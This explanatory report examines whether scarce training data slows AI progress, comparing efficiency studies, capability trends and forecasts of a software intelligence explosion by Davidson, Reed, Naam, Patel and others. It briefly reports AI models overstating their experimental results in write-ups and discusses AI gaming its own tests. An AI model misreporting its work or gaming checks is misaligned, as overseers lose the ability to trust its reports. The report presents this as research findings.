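Better recipes may also matter more than their 3.7-fold gain suggests. Patel and Han argue that much research on models has made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and an experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

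### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, far too little to explain the 22,000-fold total reduction that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023.

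They found a much larger effect when they compared transformers, the networks behind current language models, with older LSTM networks. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers already using transformers could therefore become more efficient relative to LSTMs each year just by training larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the move to the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters for 3.7, and everything else they included for 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. This is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier total, and the researchers suggest that better data selection could explain part of the difference.

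They ran no experiments on datasets, but used other researchers' work to estimate that better data produced at most a threefold gain. They considered this estimate too uncertain to include in their total. Even if data explained the whole 6.5-fold difference, it would account for only 19 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

This seems to contradict Patel and Han's result, but the two studies compared different things. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and found the best ratio of data to parameters for every recipe. Their experiment therefore excluded the gains from switching to transformers and from improving that ratio, which were the two largest in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Both results could be right if transformers brought the largest single gain and better data brought most of the later improvement in small models.

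The extrapolation is a weak point, however, because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and extended the trend about five orders of magnitude further. Ho adds that models improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

| Estimate | Period | Efficiency gain per year | What it implies about data |
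|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | Not separated from algorithms |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, LLaMA as reference | Recent models | 5× | Not separated from algorithms |
| Ho's 2026 guess | Recent models | 10× | An important part, with no figure |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | At most 3× over the whole period, not included |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 52 to 92% of the gain |

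Data's contribution to recent progress is therefore very uncertain. Patel and Han found that better data alone raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year. If data accounted for 72 per cent of Ho's tenfold annual gain, it would have raised efficiency about fivefold a year, as much as the growth in compute. Nobody has measured that share for large models or for post-training, so the higher figure is speculative.

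### The capability trend and the predicted shortage

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows faster progress since 2024. Villalobos and colleagues first forecast that high-quality text would run short by then, which might have caused a visible slowdown in test scores. Epoch AI reports that the best score among models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

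The latest record is slightly above even that trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, whereas the trend predicted about 168 for that week (90 per cent interval roughly 164 to 174). The comparison is not exact because Epoch AI re-estimates scores as results come in. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and 169 in November.

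These figures clearly contradict any prediction that AI progress as a whole would slow by 2026. They don't test the revised forecast of a shortage around 2028.

These estimates also don't show whether scarce text held progress back, because gains from reinforcement learning could have hidden a slowdown in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. The acceleration began with the first reasoning models and was mainly in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. The index can't separate the gains from reinforcement learning from a slowdown in pre-training, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

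If more text had added 2 points a year from September 2024, the best score would now be about 4 points higher, and developers would have reached today's level nearly four months earlier. The recorded scores are equally consistent with the possibility that extra text would have added nothing. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to train two large models in the same way on different amounts of text.

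### What researchers say about the importance of data

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers to estimate how much less progress there would have been if only half as much effort had gone into training datasets. It asked the same about half the gains in affordable compute and half as many researchers. The questions come from a 2016 survey of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of that survey between June and August 2022.

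Answers to such questions can rank the inputs but can't divide up past progress. A researcher could consistently answer 40 per cent for each of the three inputs, a total of 120 per cent, because losing any one makes the others less useful. Halving the effort also wouldn't necessarily halve the data, since a single crawl of the web can collect trillions of tokens. Both surveys came before reasoning models, so they can't reflect what developers have since gained from training on problems with checkable answers.

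In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts what would contribute most to human-level AI. Some algorithmic approaches ranked highest, followed by computing and then data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers what limited their own work. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and they rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Many of the rejected projects probably needed specialised data, such as medical records, so the result is better evidence of gaps in coverage than of a general shortage of text.

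## How forecasters and their critics treat data

Forecasters who predict when AGI will arrive rarely include the supply of data as a separate input. Most extrapolate the overall pace of progress, so they implicitly assume that developers will keep finding enough data. Their critics think this assumption will fail once AI has to learn work that nobody has recorded.

### Where data enters the forecasts

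Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling can continue to 2030 is the main exception. It treats data as one of four limits on the largest training run, along with electric power, chip supply and the time chips need to exchange results. At 20 tokens per parameter, its range of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens would support a run of 5 × 10²⁸ to 10³² operations. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, but did not give a date for AGI. By the same ratio, a run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens, well over the estimated stock of human text, so it would depend on images, video or synthetic data.

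In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year. Data appears mainly as a problem that AI solves for itself. In Transformer's account of such scenarios, automated researchers generate their own training data and environments, and within months they find a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Several of the team privately expected the main events in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

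The group later built a quantitative model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to automate coding, then project when developers will reach that level. One way they estimate the level is by extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate. Effective compute counts better data as greater efficiency, so a data shortage would show up in such a model only as slower growth in effective compute.

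The group's forecast dates have moved a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports the December 2025 revision, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April 2026 revision.

| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the AI 2027 scenario | Late 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence, by the new model | 2034 |
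| April 2026 | AI that a company would give up all its software engineers to keep (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo's median) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | Probably 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

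A superhuman AI researcher here means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. The last row is close to superintelligence as defined earlier.

The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. The forecasters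 then calculated a date in six ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
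| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if a software intelligence explosion happens | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from the supply of data. This matters less than it seems, because the pace METR measured already reflects any data shortages Anthropic had. The forecast dates are too early if data gets scarcer as AI takes on the remaining parts of research, and too late if AI gets better at producing data. The forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Others who accept METR's report are more cautious, including the blogger Zvi, who in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

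### Data for automating AI research

Davidson's September 2026 analysis for Forethought is the most detailed attempt to include data in these forecasts. He divides future progress into three phases. AI first catches up with people at AI research, then rapidly improves itself inside a data centre (a software intelligence explosion), and finally learns the jobs of the wider economy.

He thinks data could significantly delay the start of the explosion, though he spends little time on this. Models have plenty of code to learn from but very little data that demonstrates research taste. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only slightly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to build training data for nearly every part of AI research.

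OpenAI's records suggest that some of these gaps remain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code to serve models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they succeeded only 29 per cent of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models, the work that would relieve a data shortage. OpenAI's staff also believed they were still better than AI at judging the quality of data and choosing research directions. These gaps could close quickly, however, since the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

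### The software intelligence explosion

Davidson dates the start of the explosion to when a company could make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. People and AIs together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of research progress, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast, and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

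METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to that last figure. Either the company is near the starting point, or the arithmetic is too rough to show where that point is. Davidson calls his numbers very rough.

Davidson expects two data problems during the explosion. One is that little will have been written about new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, and would have learned far less from the original paper alone. When an AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist. The next model may use the new technique badly, and AI could fall back below human level at research for a while. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. A company can avoid it by sticking to familiar techniques, but that slows progress too.

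An AI could write the missing tutorials itself. In the experiment Kim and colleagues described, a model learned more from a small set of articles after training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites. At that rate, material on a thousand new techniques would take 840 billion tokens, about 2.5 per cent of what DeepSeek used for its larger model. That amount is manageable, but it is less clear that the text would work, because answering questions about an article is much easier than using a new method well in research.

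The other problem is that the quality of human data is limited. Filters and paid experts have brought training data closer to the best work that people can do. To go beyond that, AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support his view where a program can check the answers.

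The ceiling on data quality matters more if better data produced much of the past gain in efficiency, because forecasters extrapolate that gain. But data in some fields has been near the ceiling for a while, and Davidson notes that the ceiling's effect is probably small if progress in those fields has not slowed.

### Why a constant handicap does not stop acceleration

Davidson argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. The first two rows of the table show his figures, and the third shows a case where the handicap grows instead.

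| Data handicap | To somewhat superhuman | From there to superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Each step takes 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 1.5 times as long, then 6 times | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |

With a constant handicap, the second step is still four times as fast as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple between the steps to cancel the acceleration. That factor of four is specific to this example. If each step took 80 per cent as long as the one before without the handicap, the handicap would only have to grow by 25 per cent per step to cancel the acceleration.

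The argument is valid if the handicap stays roughly constant. That is plausible for the missing literature, since every new technique starts without one. It is less certain for data above human level, because checking could get harder as the work moves further beyond human understanding. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This estimate is his judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers only this phase.

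He doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem here, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. He is more worried about compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had argued that the feedback from AI research could outweigh diminishing returns. The usual test is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without extra hardware. But some improvements work only when training runs grow, and training runs would hardly grow during an explosion. If that halved the rate of progress, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75 and progress would slow down.

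### Learning the jobs of the wider economy

After an intelligence explosion, AI would be superhuman at AI research but would lack data on most other jobs. Davidson expects it to need no more examples than a person does to learn those jobs, because the explosion would have produced a much more sample-efficient way of learning.

One objection is that a method developed on computer tasks might fail in a hospital or a factory. Davidson replies that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. Developers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved for a life of hunting, and people also use it to study string theory. A company could also test for transfer, for example by developing a method on mathematics and code and then trying it on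 computer games, accounting software and government IT systems.

Forethought suggests recording 1,000 people in each job for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience (1,000 × 4/12 = 333). At 40 hours a week, the recordings would total about 690,000 hours, or 55 billion tokens at 22 tokens per second of video. Paying each person $100 an hour would cost $69 million per job.

How useful those recordings are depends on the learner's sample efficiency. For a learner a thousand times less efficient than a person, they are equivalent to four months of one person's experience. Davidson puts the present gap in total training tokens at five to six orders of magnitude. A gap of five orders of magnitude would make the recordings equivalent to about seven hours of experience. This exaggerates the problem, because a model that has already learned the basics needs less data for each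 new job. The recordings would also contain no project longer than four months. An accountant's recordings would miss most of the financial year, and a product manager's would rarely cover both a decision and its results.

Companies may also refuse to share their records. Davidson expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the data's owner can use. But a deal could still fail, as in his example of three firms in the sandwich business that earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third firm controls the last scarce ingredient and takes $4 of that. Each firm would therefore rather refuse while the other two sell. He still guesses that, where firms compete, AI would need no more than a year after the explosion to learn most of their work.

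### Reed's case for slow data collection

Tom Reed argued for a slower path in *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, four months before Davidson's analysis. Reed's central claim is that the relevant data doesn't exist for most tasks, so greater sample efficiency can't help. Even a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example learns nothing if there are no examples.

The web contains a lot of writing about work but few records of people doing it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Code is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Much of what experts know is also tacit, meaning that they use it but have never written it down.

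Like other sceptics, Reed doubts that simulated practice can fill the gap, partly because its scores can be misleading. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accepted. An AI that improved only against its own tests would get better scores without getting better at the real work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so a data centre can't work it out beforehand.

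Davidson agrees that the data is missing, so the dispute is mostly about how long it would take to collect and whether recordings are enough. Reed has the stronger case for work that depends on how other people react, such as running for office or negotiating a deal, because a recording shows only one of many possible outcomes. His case is weaker for bookkeeping or drafting contracts, where a recording shows most of what matters. He told Transformer that an intelligence explosion would take several years longer, even with an ambitious effort to record experts.

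Davidson cites how quickly teenagers learn to drive, while the sceptics cite how long self-driving cars took. The cars are a good guide to how long automation takes when a mistake can kill someone. Automating office work could be faster, because an AI can redo a bad spreadsheet as often as necessary.

Slow data collection would also limit how explosive growth could be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can head towards infinity in finite time only if the time for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. That couldn't happen if every round needed four months of new recordings, though growth could still be very fast. This limit doesn't apply if AI can improve itself using only data from inside the data centre, as Davidson expects.

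### Naam's doubts about the feedback loop

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that AI's self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. He argues in general terms that new ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

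A simple series illustrates Naam's estimate, although his own model is more detailed. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement f times as large. If f is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original improvement. If f reaches 1, the total grows without limit. If the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs for that, f is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent. Data shortages would lower f, but on Naam's figures the loop is too weak even without them.

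The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report looks hard to reconcile with such a weak loop, though the two measure slightly different things. A company can get one large speed-up by using AI everywhere and then have trouble getting a second. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

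His other evidence compares the benchmarks that forecasters rely on with real work inside the companies. On real work, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for flawed tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, which are also the tasks with the best training data.

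A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would delay a fixed level of ability by about 20 months if task lengths doubled every four months. But Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October, and a widening gap would mean a longer delay.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, used to be one of the best-known people arguing that data holds AI back. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that each new skill, even one as ordinary as polishing a Word document, takes hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria.

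He also argued that larger models won't close the gap in sample efficiency between AI and people. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the reduction for a model like Chinchilla is about sevenfold. People are at least thousands of times more efficient than current models, so matching them would take a different way of learning. Patel left open whether AI could find such a method before it had human-level sample efficiency itself.

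By 13 November, Patel thought it probably could. In his new essay, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said most of a decade. He cites METR's report and the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI solved famous problems without showing much ability to invent new theories.

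He argues that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which they can test. Much of the progress has come from combining known ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and researchers were already using attention, its main component, before 2017.

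Patel's new forecast is consistent with his earlier claim about experts. If automated researchers find a much more efficient training method, nobody will need hundreds of experts for each skill. But the forecast then depends on AI inventing such a method, and researchers have begun to test whether it can.

### Tests of AI inventing training methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, reports the most direct test. Owen gave two models a problem that researchers had recently solved with a new training method. He did not tell the models about the method, and he let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method's gain, even though they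 already knew of the method.

Other tests gave similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They also left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, but some of these failures don't depend on taste.

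AI does better when the goal is a number. Prime Intellect had agents without internet access speed up the training of a small language model. The starting recipe took 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but every successful change resembled something already in the literature. *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a benchmark with ten training algorithms and a four-hour limit, on which agents sometimes found an improvement, but not reliably.

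These results are compatible with Patel's argument, since he expects most progress to come from persistent work on measurable problems. They are harder to reconcile with a rapid leap in sample efficiency, if that leap requires an idea unlike anything in the literature. But the test budgets were small. OpenAI ran up to 10,000 copies of a model at once in its work on Navier–Stokes, and nobody has published a test on that scale of whether models can invent training methods. The models have also improved since the tests. OpenAI staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

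### The assumptions behind the different dates

The two sides disagree about dates mainly because they make different assumptions about the periods before and after the explosion. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in December 2027 and the explosion took five months without data problems, superintelligence at AI research would arrive in May 2028. If data problems doubled that time, the most Davidson expects, it would arrive in October. Even then, his guess for competitive industries implies that AI could do most of their work by late 2029.

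Much larger delays are possible if research taste has to be learned from human examples. Davidson and Patel both expect AI to improve quickly at research because it can run experiments and measure the results. Reed thinks AI research involves many skills that people learn only through long experience, such as running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects. If he is right, the December 2027 starting date is too early, perhaps by years, and a forecaster who extrapolates from tasks with good data will miss the delay.

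Forecasters and their critics also disagree about whether a learning method found in a data centre will work elsewhere with little new data. A developer could test this now by giving a model a few hundred hours of recordings from a job absent from its training data, then comparing its performance with a human trainee's. If the model succeeded at several unrelated jobs, that would undermine much of Reed's argument. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Davidson expects the intelligence explosion itself to produce the necessary learning method.
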